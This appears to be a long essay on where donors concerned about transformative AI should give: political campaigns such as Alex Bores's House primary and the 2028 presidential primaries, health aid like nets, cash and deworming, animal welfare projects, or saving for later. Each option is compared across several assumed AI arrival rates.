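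They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also changed minds at first, but the effect faded. In an earlier experiment, television advertising in the 2006 race for governor of Texas also moved voters noticeably, but most of the effect was gone within a week or two.

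These results apply to persuasion, but campaigns can also win by getting their supporters to vote. Most of the experiments tested phone calls, visits and letters, so they are weaker evidence about television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied television advertising across many American elections and found that it shifted votes, more for lower offices than for the presidency.

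Campaign spending is more promising in primaries. Most people vote for their usual party in a general election regardless of the ads they see, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, and many voters know little about any of them. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries, though from far fewer experiments. Turnout is also lower, so one percentage point was about 900 votes in Bores's primary, compared with around 3,000 in a typical House general election.

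This advantage can disappear when everyone tries to use it. Super PACs spent about $27 million on Bores's race, roughly $300 per vote cast. After that much advertising, another leaflet probably persuades very few people.

Donations can also help donors get meetings with whoever wins. In a separate experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend if the group said the visitors were donors. This may be why Leading the Future gave so much to candidates who would have won anyway. A donor who wants to explain AI risk to Congress could also give to likely winners, perhaps wasting less money than in a close race.

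### From dollars to decisions about AI

To compare donating to a campaign with donating to bed nets, a donor needs to estimate how many votes her money would win, how much those votes would raise the chance of victory, how victory would change policy, and how that policy would affect people's lives. Neyman published such an estimate when Bores entered the race in October 2025, and Dickens rebuilt the electoral part of it in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025).

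Neyman began with a rule of thumb that a campaign can gain one vote for $100, which he tripled to $300 for New York. He then estimated the chance that a few more votes would change the result. His simplest model assumed that the winning margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so there was a 1-in-30 chance that it would be under one point. It also assumed that Bores had a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, an even chance of finishing second. Multiplying these gives a 1.1% chance that Bores would lose by less than a point. Using a more detailed model, Neyman settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

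On these numbers, $300,000 buys 1,000 votes and raises the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, so each point costs about $190,000. Neyman doubled the estimated value of donations made in 2025, because early fundraising attracts endorsements, then reduced it by 10% because the donations might provoke the other side to spend more. These adjustments lowered the cost per point to $105,000.

Dickens thought this method was reasonable but the cost of a vote was very uncertain. He found one study that implied $145 a vote in the 1990s, and another that implied a cost too low to believe. His middle range for the price of a point ran from $36,000 to $380,000. He also thought the 10% deduction for opposing money was too small, though he had no evidence for a better figure.

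By April 2026, Neyman estimated that each additional vote would cost about $700, because so much money had already entered the race. A close result also looked about 1.5 times as likely as before, which would make the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes roughly 2.4%. At those figures, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would cost about $290,000.

For the remaining steps, Neyman guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by five percentage points. He attributed a tenth of the government's influence to Congress and thought that Bores could make Congress's decisions on AI 2% better. He then doubled the result because Bores might later become a senator or join the cabinet. Multiplied together, these figures imply that a win would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. The table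 compares his estimates with more cautious ones and treats a catastrophe as the death of all eight billion people alive.

| Step | Neyman's estimates | More cautious guesses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $700 | $1,400 | Experiments and past elections, few of them primaries |
| Chance that 1,000 more votes change the winner | 2.4% | 2.4% | Polls and past primaries |
| Improvement in Congress's AI decisions if he wins | 2% | 0.2% | Only his record in the state legislature |
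| Congress's share of the government's influence on AI | 10% | 10% | Judgement |
| Reduction in catastrophe risk from wise government | 5 points | 1 point | Judgement |
| Multiplier for later, higher offices | 2 | 1 | How often House members rise |
| **Cost per life saved** | **$18** | **$3,600** | |

At $18 per life saved, the campaign would be more than a hundred times as cost-effective as the public health programmes in Tarsney's comparison, which save a life for about $3,000. At $3,600, it would be slightly less cost-effective than those programmes. The cost of a vote accounts for only a factor of two in the two-hundredfold difference between the columns. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from steps that nobody has tested, so better research on campaign advertising would hardly narrow the range.

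Some evidence suggests that changing the winner changes policy. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler (2004) compared House districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost, and found that the representatives from the two groups voted very differently in Congress. Two Democrats competing for a safe seat would differ much less. If Lasher votes for AI safeguards whenever they come up, electing Bores instead would have added only Bores's expertise and effort.

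Those could still matter, because most members know little about AI. Neyman thought that a member who prioritised AI safety could plausibly get a $1 billion item for it into the federal budget. Allowing for the chance of failure, he expected Bores's election to add around $50 million a year for technical safety research. But a new member competes for funding with hundreds of colleagues, so even the $50 million average seems optimistic.

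The donor should also compare the campaign with direct preparation, since both are meant to influence the same decisions. In December 2025, Neyman estimated that giving to Bores was about 25 times as good as giving to standard AI safety charities. By April, a percentage point cost nearly three times as much. That alone would reduce the multiple to about nine, but he had also come to expect more from a win.

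His original case compared the campaign with funding careers in AI policy, a comparison that is easier to judge. He guessed that $500,000 to $1 million could create one additional career. At $85,000 a point, his price for donations on the first day of the campaign, winning the seat was equivalent to $8.5 million, or around ten such careers, and he thought Bores would do more good in Congress than ten ordinary policy specialists. At April's price, Bores would have needed to do more good than 30 to 60 of them, which is much harder to believe. This suggests that a donor who likes a candidate should give early or fund something else.

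Bores's defeat is consistent with the estimate, because Neyman gave him only a 20% chance of winning at first and 30% in April. The race wasn't extremely close, and donations like these usually don't change who wins. Most of their expected value comes from the small chance that a race is extremely close.

An individual donor could give Bores at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Someone who wanted to give $1 million would have to use a super PAC, and Neyman guessed that super PAC money was about a quarter as effective as early donations to the campaign. Donations are also public, and Neyman warned that giving to one party might keep someone out of a job in an administration run by the other. This risk matters for donors who hope to work on AI in government.

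### The 2028 presidential primaries

Some people who fear AI think the most useful thing voters can do is choose a president, from either party, who shares their concern. A president appoints the heads of agencies, controls the export of advanced chips and decides what the government buys, and can do much of this without Congress. The incumbent can't run again in 2028, so both parties' nominations will be open.

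Neyman's method gives a rough estimate of the value of such a win. Suppose the president has half of the government's influence on AI, and a president who understood the danger would make 20% better decisions. Electing her would then do 25 times as much good as electing Bores. If a percentage point in a House primary is worth paying $290,000 for, a point in the presidential primary is worth paying about $7 million for.

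Advertising probably can't win an election for an unknown candidate. Michael Bloomberg spent around $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic primaries and won only American Samoa. A donor who backed such a candidate for their views on AI would have a far smaller budget and less than two years.

Persuading people who will run anyway looks more feasible. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom some see as a contender, said in his victory speech that tech leaders were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Vice President JD Vance, a likely Republican contender, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but has also dismissed much of the concern about AI safety as hand-wringing. Both clearly know about the issue, and neither has to settle his policy until the campaign begins.

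The usual reply is that AI won't decide the primaries because voters care more about other things. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), citing polls, reports that the public is wary of AI but doesn't yet rank it high among the issues that decide votes. In an exit poll reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. These findings can both be true, because a voter can call five issues a major factor and still rank AI fifth. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

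Voters have little interest in AI safety, so it would be unwise to build a presidential campaign around it. That lack of interest may make it easier to quietly influence candidates, because they can adopt a sensible position on a minor issue without losing many votes. Advisers, donors and a few informed supporters have more influence on such an issue than they would on abortion or taxes. Interest in AI could rise quickly after a serious accident or mass layoffs, and candidates who had already hired good advisers would be better prepared to respond.

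The donor should offer the same help to contenders in both parties. If each party has an even chance of winning the presidency, a group that works with only one party has no influence on the president half the time.

### How a campaign can backfire

Working with both parties also reduces the risk that AI safety becomes a partisan cause. The 2026 elections made it somewhat more partisan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats won races by attacking technology companies, while the industry's largest donors gave mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk alone spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. Several Democrats in Congress treated the results as a mandate to act against the companies.

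Making AI safety a Democratic cause might help to pass AI laws in states that Democrats control. It would help much less in Washington, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president can veto them until January 2029. Suppose a safety bill has a 20% chance of passing if both parties are open to it, and 8% if it becomes a Democratic cause. A campaign that elects a champion of the bill, and so raises its chances by one percentage point, would still lower them overall if it made the bill more than about eight percentage points more likely to become a Democratic cause.

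The parties have not yet divided completely. Besides Maloy, Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, supports state AI regulation. Leading the Future helped elect Democrats too, including Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Donors could help keep it this way by supporting candidates in each party's primaries for its safe seats.

A second danger is that spending on one side provokes spending on the other. If each dollar spent for a candidate prompts another 50 cents against her, and both sides' money is equally effective, the opposing money cancels half of the donation's effect. In Bores's race, each network had a reason to spend more because the other did, and their combined spending far exceeded what Neyman had expected in October. Other groups have since joined, including Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. It spent more than $1 million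 in 2026 and plans to continue. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

Even a successful candidate may change position. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Donalds before he endorsed the state regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails". Donors who want safeguards could be disappointed in the same way. Wiener will represent a city where several leading AI companies are based, and his victory statement mentioned AI alongside housing, health care, clean energy and public transport, according to the L.A. Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026).

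A candidate who has already spent political capital on an AI law is less likely to drop the subject than one who has only filled in a questionnaire. That was a good reason to prefer Bores, Wiener and Rutinel to other candidates who said similar things about AI.

### Choosing a candidate

The donor could also choose candidates for their general competence or their respect for democratic limits, and give less weight to their views on AI. A candidate with strong views on AI is most useful if Congress takes up a serious bill and her views turn out to be right. A rule that seems wise in 2026 might be harmful by 2028, as Watney's example of training models on alignment research shows, so it matters whether she changes her mind when the evidence changes.

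General competence in a legislator is useful whichever danger comes first, because a member who reads bills carefully and hires good staff can learn about AI when she has to. But one competent member has little effect on a legislature of 435, and competent legislators, like competent governments, can pursue bad aims. If a donor mainly wants expertise, training the officials and aides who stay on between elections will often be cheaper than electing someone.

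Respect for democratic limits matters most if AI lets a leader take power permanently. Amodei fears an automated army that obeys unlawful orders, and that danger depends on who gives the orders. In such a crisis, a few members of the president's own party might decide whether Congress restrains him or her. Having elected people with excellent views on model testing would help little if they always voted with their leader.

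Voters seldom choose candidates for their willingness to respect limits on their power. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) showed Americans pairs of imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of voters in either party punished their own party's candidate for supporting such measures. Extra support for candidates who respect limits might therefore be valuable, especially in primaries for safe seats, where voters can choose such a candidate without helping the other party.

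The donor has to apply the same test to both parties, or she will end up calling her opponents dangerous and her allies principled. She could ask whether a candidate has accepted an election defeat, obeyed a court ruling they disliked, or opposed an expansion of power by a president or governor of their own party. The last question is the most informative, because a politician risks nothing by objecting to the other party.

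Candidates don't always have all of these qualities, and how the donor weighs them should depend on when she expects the main decisions about AI. If she expects Congress to vote on AI within two years, a generally able member will have little time to learn the subject, so a record on AI law deserves more weight. If she expects the main decisions in the 2030s, a candidate's current views on AI will matter less than whether the candidate learns quickly and accepts limits on their own side's power.

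## Aid with immediate returns: health and animal welfare

A donor who backs a losing candidate usually achieves nothing, but one who buys bed nets can be fairly confident of saving some children's lives, whoever wins the election. Some aid of this kind has immediate benefits, but several well-known charities produce much of their benefit when today's children are working adults, which may be after the transition to transformative AI. People who expect that transition soon often choose such aid because they assume it helps immediately.

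### When the benefits come

Pain relief is about as fast as aid can be. Morphine helps a dying cancer patient within the hour, and nothing that happens later can undo that relief. Getting the drug to her may take longer. If a charity needs three years to change the rules that keep opioids out of hospitals, the chance that transformative AI arrives first is 26% at an arrival rate of 10% a year and 45% at 20%.

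Cash transfers work slightly more slowly. The charity GiveDirectly sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to households in poor parts of five African countries. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), recipients in Rwanda consume 76% more in the first year, and their gains over the next nine years total 134% of the first year's gain, so about 43% of what they gain comes in the first year. The recipients' own consumption makes up half of the programme's estimated value. Another third goes to people in nearby villages where the recipients spend money, and about 8% comes from preventing young children's deaths.

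A malaria net protects people for about two years, but the benefits can last much longer. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) attributes 59% of the value of nets in Uganda to preventing deaths of children under five and 9% to preventing deaths of older people. The other 32% is extra income that children earn as adults because they had less malaria when they were young. Even after cutting the income estimate by 70%, GiveWell is nervous about giving it so much weight, since the evidence comes from two studies of old campaigns to eradicate malaria.

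Deworming charities give children cheap pills that kill parasitic worms. A child may feel better within weeks, but nearly all the benefit GiveWell counts is higher income in adulthood. GiveWell relies mainly on a Kenyan trial, which it describes as measuring income about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Children who received two to three extra years of deworming earned about 13% more per hour as adults. By GiveWell's accounting, then, deworming is a slow intervention, much like zoning reform.

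Donations can also go unspent for some time. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a donated dollar may be uncommitted, promised for later delivery or already at work. GiveWell's May 2025 deworming grant pays mostly for work in 2027. If the arrival rate of transformative AI is 10% a year, there is an 82% chance that it won't arrive during a two-year wait before the work starts. If the rate is 20%, the chance is 67%.

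### GiveWell's allowance for an uncertain future

GiveWell discounts later income by 4% a year but doesn't discount the deaths it prevents. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) builds the 4% from three parts. The first, 1.7%, is included because people will be richer later, so extra money will help them less. Another 0.9% accounts for benefits that probably compound over time but aren't in GiveWell's model, such as lower stress and better nutrition. The remaining 1.4% accounts for events that could prevent the benefit entirely, such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the structure of the economy. A second researcher who worked on the question preferred 6% but thought 4% was reasonable.

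The 1.4% is meant to cover events like transformative AI. But a rate of 1.4% a year implies about a 50% chance that no such event happens in the next 50 years. The expert panel's forecast for AGI alone is equivalent to about 2% a year, and that is one of the slowest forecasts the donor has to consider.

Reviewers of GiveWell's discount rate have mostly proposed small changes. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommends 4.3%. Joshi, of the research group SoGive, recommends 4.8%, mainly to give more weight to the risk of catastrophes, and finds that this lowers the value of deworming by about 15%. An older critique, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, proposed a larger change, to 7%, based on a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That rate would lower the value of deworming by 45 to 46%.

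### Deworming, cash and nets at three arrival rates

The donor can redo this calculation with the arrival rates she used for housing and visas. She adds the arrival rate to GiveWell's 4% and assumes that income gains stop when transformative AI arrives. For deworming, she assumes the extra income starts seven years after treatment and stays constant for 40 years. This gives a 46% loss at a discount rate of 7%, the same as in the critique, so it is probably close to GiveWell's own model. For cash, she assumes the gains in years 2 to 10 are spread evenly and the benefits to neighbours have the same timing. For nets, she assumes families hang them immediately and the later income has the same timing as for deworming.

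GiveWell measures charities in multiples of its older estimate of the value of cash transfers. It now estimates that cash transfers in Rwanda are worth 3.3 times that value and mosquito nets in Uganda 15.5 times. For deworming in parts of Nigeria, GiveWell (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 11 to 15 times, so the table starts from the midpoint, 13.

| Programme | No AI | 3% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
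|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, Rwanda | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Deworming, Nigeria | 13 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Nets, Uganda, each saved life counted in full | 15.5 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Nets, Uganda, counting only life before transformative AI | 15.5 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

As the assumed arrival rate of transformative AI rises, deworming falls from four times as good as cash to a third as good. The two are equal at about 9% a year, close to the donor's own 7%. At 10% they are effectively tied, and deworming would be slightly ahead if she removed GiveWell's 1.4% to avoid counting AI twice.

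Deworming would also beat cash again if a small share of the yearly income gain continued after transformative AI. The break-even share is 2.5% at an arrival rate of 10%, and 13% at an arrival rate of 20%. Readers of the critique gave reasons for and against counting these later gains. AI might transform rich countries years before it changes much in rural Nigeria, in which case healthier workers there would go on earning more for a while. But if Nigerians shared in great wealth, a little extra income would matter less to them.

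I'd still hesitate to choose deworming for its retained share, because the estimate of 13 is itself weak. GiveWell thinks its model probably overstates the value of continued deworming. The model assumes that without the programme, children's risk of infection would return to what it was before deworming began, although years of treatment have made worms much rarer. In Kenya the share of people infected with common intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% a decade later. GiveWell no longer treats deworming as a high priority.

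Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* challenges the assumption in GiveWell's model that the income gain from deworming stays level for 40 years. The Kenyan data could also mean that the gain shrinks by 12% a year, which would reduce the total by 60%. If the gain does shrink, short timelines matter less, because more of the gain comes early and the total is smaller.

### What a saved life is worth

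The two rows for nets differ only in how they count the years a child lives after transformative AI arrives. A child who survives malaria at age two might live another 60 years. At an arrival rate of 10% a year, she would live about ten of those years, on average, before transformative AI. If the donor placed no value on the other 50, nets would do no better than cash.

It makes sense to count the years after AI arrives too, because the child is still alive then. If the donor sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and otherwise expects life to be at least as good as it is now, the child can expect about 52 more years, so nearly all of the value remains. Nets prevent the death soon, but most of the benefit to the child comes later.

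She might live far longer than that. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when the world should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and those who die before it arrives miss any benefits it could bring, which he expects to include cures for ageing. He assumes people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, he assumes everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years.

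If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launch.

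These results depend on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom leaves that broader view for later work and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He also doesn't address whether the country that leads in AI would benefit more than others, which a donor to African health programmes has to consider.

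His premise still matters for aid. Suppose the Ugandan child has an even chance, if there is no catastrophe, of getting the treatments that let her live 1,400 years. With the same 15% chance of catastrophe and a 10% arrival rate, she can expect about 630 more years. Preventing her death would be worth ten times as much as the usual 60 years suggest. But if the donor discounts each year of life by 3%, as Bostrom does in some of his models, 1,400 years are worth only about 20% more than 60. The donor's discount rate therefore matters more here than her timelines do.

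Bostrom's premise would also change whose lives look most valuable to save. Health economists would normally say a child who gains 60 years benefits six times as much as a 75-year-old who gains ten. But if transformative AI has a 10% arrival rate per year, the older person has a 63% chance of living until it arrives, and the child is almost certain to. If both would then get centuries of healthy life, the child's gain is only about 1.6 times as large. Treatments that keep old people alive a little longer would look much more valuable than they do now. I wouldn't redirect health aid on this basis, because the argument holds only if AI cures ageing soon and the cure reaches people who can't afford a bed net.

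The child may also live to face the dangers of AI. If a catastrophe kills her at twelve, she will still have had ten years she would otherwise have missed. Saving her would harm her only if her remaining life were worse than no life at all. That is possible under a cruel permanent regime, but it seems much less likely than an ordinary life or an early death.

### What large health funders say

The clearest statement by a major funder is Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). In July, the organisation raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Its main reason was that it expects much more money for global health in the future, so it wants to fund the best opportunities while they are still cheap and help charities grow. Rapid AI progress was a secondary reason. If the transition goes safely, the world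 could become far richer and need less aid, so a fixed budget does more good now.

Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger and Otis Reid have different AI timelines but agreed on the direction. The extra money also reduces how much good each additional dollar does. Coefficient Giving now accepts health projects that save a year of healthy life for $100, half as cost-effective as its previous standard. GiveWell has lowered its bar from 8 to 6 times its older estimate of the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. The donor's gift might therefore fund a less cost-effective programme than those in the table, even if her view of AI hasn't changed.

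GiveWell doesn't seem to have published a view on AI timelines. Its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell used AI to look for mistakes in its analysis. One issue it found with AI was that floods make water muddier, which could make chlorine less effective than it was in trials.

Short timelines can also change which health projects a funder supports. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) invited proposals for health and development work that would still make sense in a world transformed by AI. If AI finds cures quickly, the delays will be in clinical trials, approval and delivery, and poor countries may wait longest. Possible grants include a new organisation to work out who gets access to drugs that AI discovers, and early planning for an international fund to share the benefits of AI with poor people. Such work could have a retained share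 above 1, as faster drug approval in the United States could, but there is much less evidence for it than for nets.

Someone convinced that AI will arrive soon might wonder why she is working on health at all. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* advises funders who don't plan to move into AI safety within the next 6 to 12 months. A reader thought it odd to accept very short timelines without reconsidering whether to move, and the writer agreed. Cook's spending model met the same objection. A donor may still want some of her giving to be certain to help people.

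### Shrimp, hens and wild animals

Animal charities vary even more in how soon they help. Many farmed shrimp die slowly in air or on ice. A charity can buy a processing plant an electric stunner that makes shrimp unconscious before slaughter, and the shrimp benefit as soon as workers start using it. Cage-free campaigns press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies usually give themselves several years because farmers have to rebuild their barns, and some companies miss their deadlines.

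Research on wild animals takes much longer. To help wild birds, for example, scientists first have to learn how to measure their welfare, then find out which diseases or parasites hurt them most, and then work out whether anyone can help without causing worse problems elsewhere. Changing what the public thinks animals deserve may take a generation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a stunner starts working six months after the donation and wears out ten years later, a cage-free campaign helps hens from year 3 to year 18, and wild animal research helps from year 15 to year 55. The table shows how much of each project's value remains with a 3% discount rate and no retained share.

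| Project | 3% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunner | 86% | 62% | 41% |
| Cage-free campaign | 75% | 40% | 19% |
| Wild animal research | 41% | 7% | 1% |

Some animal welfare donors have already moved money to faster projects because of AI. Others reply that short AI timelines don't rule out slow projects. They argue that few people put the chance of the world staying much the same for ten years below 10%, and that a large enough payoff in that case could justify funding a slow project. If the fast project is certain to work and the slow one works only in that 10% of cases, the slow one's payoff has to be more than ten times as large. Some advocates put the threshold at five times, which is right only if the fast project has a 50% chance of working.

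A tenfold advantage isn't absurd for wild animal research, since there are vastly more wild animals than farmed ones. A donor who accepts the arithmetic may still reject a project with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. She would then be choosing to do less good on average to avoid the risk of making no difference.

Long plans can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Wild animal research needs funders to stay interested, governments to stay stable, policymakers to keep listening to scientists, people to keep their influence over natural habitats, and researchers to find something useful. If each of these five conditions has a 97% chance of holding in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold for 15 years is only 10%. Including a 10% chance each year that transformative AI arrives lowers this to about 2%. In practice the conditions would tend to fail together,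 for instance in a war, so the true chance of success is probably higher.

A donor who takes these risks seriously may prefer shrimp stunners to wild animal research even before she considers AI, because stunners don't look obviously worse and she can learn within months whether they work. Considering AI would strengthen that preference.

This reasoning works best for people with fairly long timelines. People who use it generally assume there is less than a 90% chance that transformative AI will change everything relevant to animals within 20 years. The chance that it arrives within that time is 45% at an annual arrival rate of 3%, 86% at 10% and 98% at 20%. Its arrival might not change everything for animals, but at the highest rate the case for a 15-year plan depends almost entirely on what happens after the transition.

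Any comparison of these projects with bed nets or cash transfers also depends on how much shrimp and hens can suffer, which nobody knows. Some people doubt that we can even tell which animal projects do more good than harm. This is harder to judge for wild animals, where helping one species can hurt another, than for stunning shrimp that a processing plant is about to kill anyway.

### Values at the time of the transition

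The main reason to work on public values despite short timelines is that the transition might lock those values in. If the people who shape powerful AI cared little about animals, that neglect could last for a very long time and spread to any new place where people farm. A modest improvement in attitudes just before the transition could then matter more than sparing billions of hens from cages.

In a 2025 review of the implications of transformative AI for animal welfare, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West suggest thinking in terms of eras. AI could change the world so much that advocates' current methods stop working. For example, a supermarket chain's pledge has no effect if farms and supermarkets no longer exist in their present form. Advocates therefore have to say whether a project should produce results before such a change or still have an effect after it.

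A broad campaign to change public values is likely to take effect too late. If it needs 15 years to have much effect, the chance that transformative AI arrives after that is 22% at an arrival rate of 10% a year and 5% at 20%. Values may also change without the campaign. If AI makes cheap meat without animals, people will find it much easier to condemn factory farms. That would be good for animals, but the campaign would have made less difference. AI could instead make factory farms cheaper and harder for outsiders to inspect, in which case earlier campaigning would matter more.

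Persuading AI companies to have their models give weight to animal suffering is a shorter path, because it involves a few dozen people instead of a whole population. Advocates could also test the result by asking the models questions. This work is direct preparation for transformative AI, so the donor should compare it with other work on AI. She shouldn't add its possible benefits to the value of a shrimp stunner, because buying one does almost nothing to change what those few dozen people think.

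### The price of certainty

Nets also have a tiny effect on the AI transition. A two-year-old saved by a net in 2027 will be eleven in 2036, and the donor thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. The child won't be old enough to vote on AI laws or run a laboratory in time to influence the main decisions.

The donor instead gets a much better estimate. GiveWell varied each uncertain input to its Uganda model within what its staff considered the middle half of likely values. No single change moved the result outside a range of 8 to 21 times the older cash estimate. Several errors in the same direction could move it further, and GiveWell admits that it has done too little to check its past predictions. Even so, this range is far narrower than the one for Alex Bores's campaign, which spans a factor of two hundred.

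In Uganda, mosquito nets save a life for about $5,000, so $1 million saves about 200 people. A project that lowered the risk of AI killing all eight billion people by 1 in 40 million would save the same number in expectation. A donor who believes that $1 million of safety research lowers the risk by 1 in a million should expect it to save 40 times as many lives as the nets. If she thinks 1 in a billion is more realistic, she should expect the nets to save 25 times as many lives as the research. GiveWell's estimates range from $3,000 to $8,000 a life across countries, which hardly affects the comparison.

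## Saving money and leaving work for later

The donor could also invest the money she would have spent on nets or a candidate and give it away during the transition, when she may have more of it and know better what to fund. A policy researcher could similarly leave a hard question to people who will know more than she does and have capable AI to help them. An action this year therefore has to be better than both waiting and the other things they could do this year.

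### Work that later AI can do

The case for waiting starts from an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over research and technology advances very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A sceptic might conclude that we should work only on keeping AI under control, because our other preparations won't matter if that fails, and if it succeeds, we can ask AI to solve everything else.

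MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can be left for later. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, a scientist who searches for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until then. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later, because the technology will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion, but they want at least a few people to understand it.

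Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. The group would then control the more powerful AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

Some opportunities also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or training an official takes years, and better AI might not make either much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replays the last century at ten times the speed to show how badly people cope when events speed up and they don't. In this version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to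 decide how to answer an ultimatum.

Rivals can strike some bargains only while neither knows who will win. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. But the winner might be strong enough to break the agreement, so the two countries would also need a way to enforce it after one of them has won.

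A researcher who leaves work for a useful AI system can also prepare for that system now, by collecting the data it will need or changing the purchasing and privacy rules that might stop officials from using it. Getting its help even a few months sooner could matter a lot if everything else is moving quickly.

### Zoning, visas and elections

By this test, zoning reform can wait, because a city that keeps its old rules until 2035 can still change them then, and robots may build the homes faster. Tenants would still miss out on savings in the meantime, which is a good reason to act now. A tax on land values might be more urgent, because landowners will fight it harder once they know how much AI has added to their wealth.

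Visas for safety researchers can't wait, because they have to do their research before the transition. Permanent residence can't wait either for a migrant who must hold it for five years to become a citizen. A general expansion of visas for engineers is less urgent as preparation, because AI may soon do much of their work.

Elections have the firmest deadlines. A donor who sits out the 2028 presidential election can't use better AI in 2030 to change its result. She also can't fully make up for missed elections with a larger gift later, because the law caps direct gifts to candidates. As *We need unhobbled donors* points out, this means influence on a campaign depends largely on the number of donors.

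### Which timelines deserve most weight

People who expect a range of arrival dates for transformative AI often concentrate on the earliest, reasoning that few others are preparing for them and that the danger is greatest then. MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They define leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given timeline turns out to be right, and they account for the timeline's probability separately.

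Forethought divides impact into two kinds. The first is lowering the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. A donor who looks only at how much takeover risk she can remove leaves out how good the future would be without a takeover.

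They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, in a world much like the present one. AI then improves very rapidly. Safety groups have plenty of money but too little time to spend it well.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China might. Governments and companies have had years to get used to AI, and it improves more slowly after automation.
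- **End of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers understand the problem better but may have less influence over whoever is building AI.

If transformative AI arrives later, people will have more time to build up resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. But other people would have noticed the danger by then, so the best projects might already have funding. The world would also spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power war before it had advanced AI to help prevent them.

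Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be if there were no takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people in power with good values, and avoiding later failures of judgement or cooperation. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both think the risk of a coup in the United States is higher in 2027, while China is more likely to gain overwhelming power by 2045. If China did, they think extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time.

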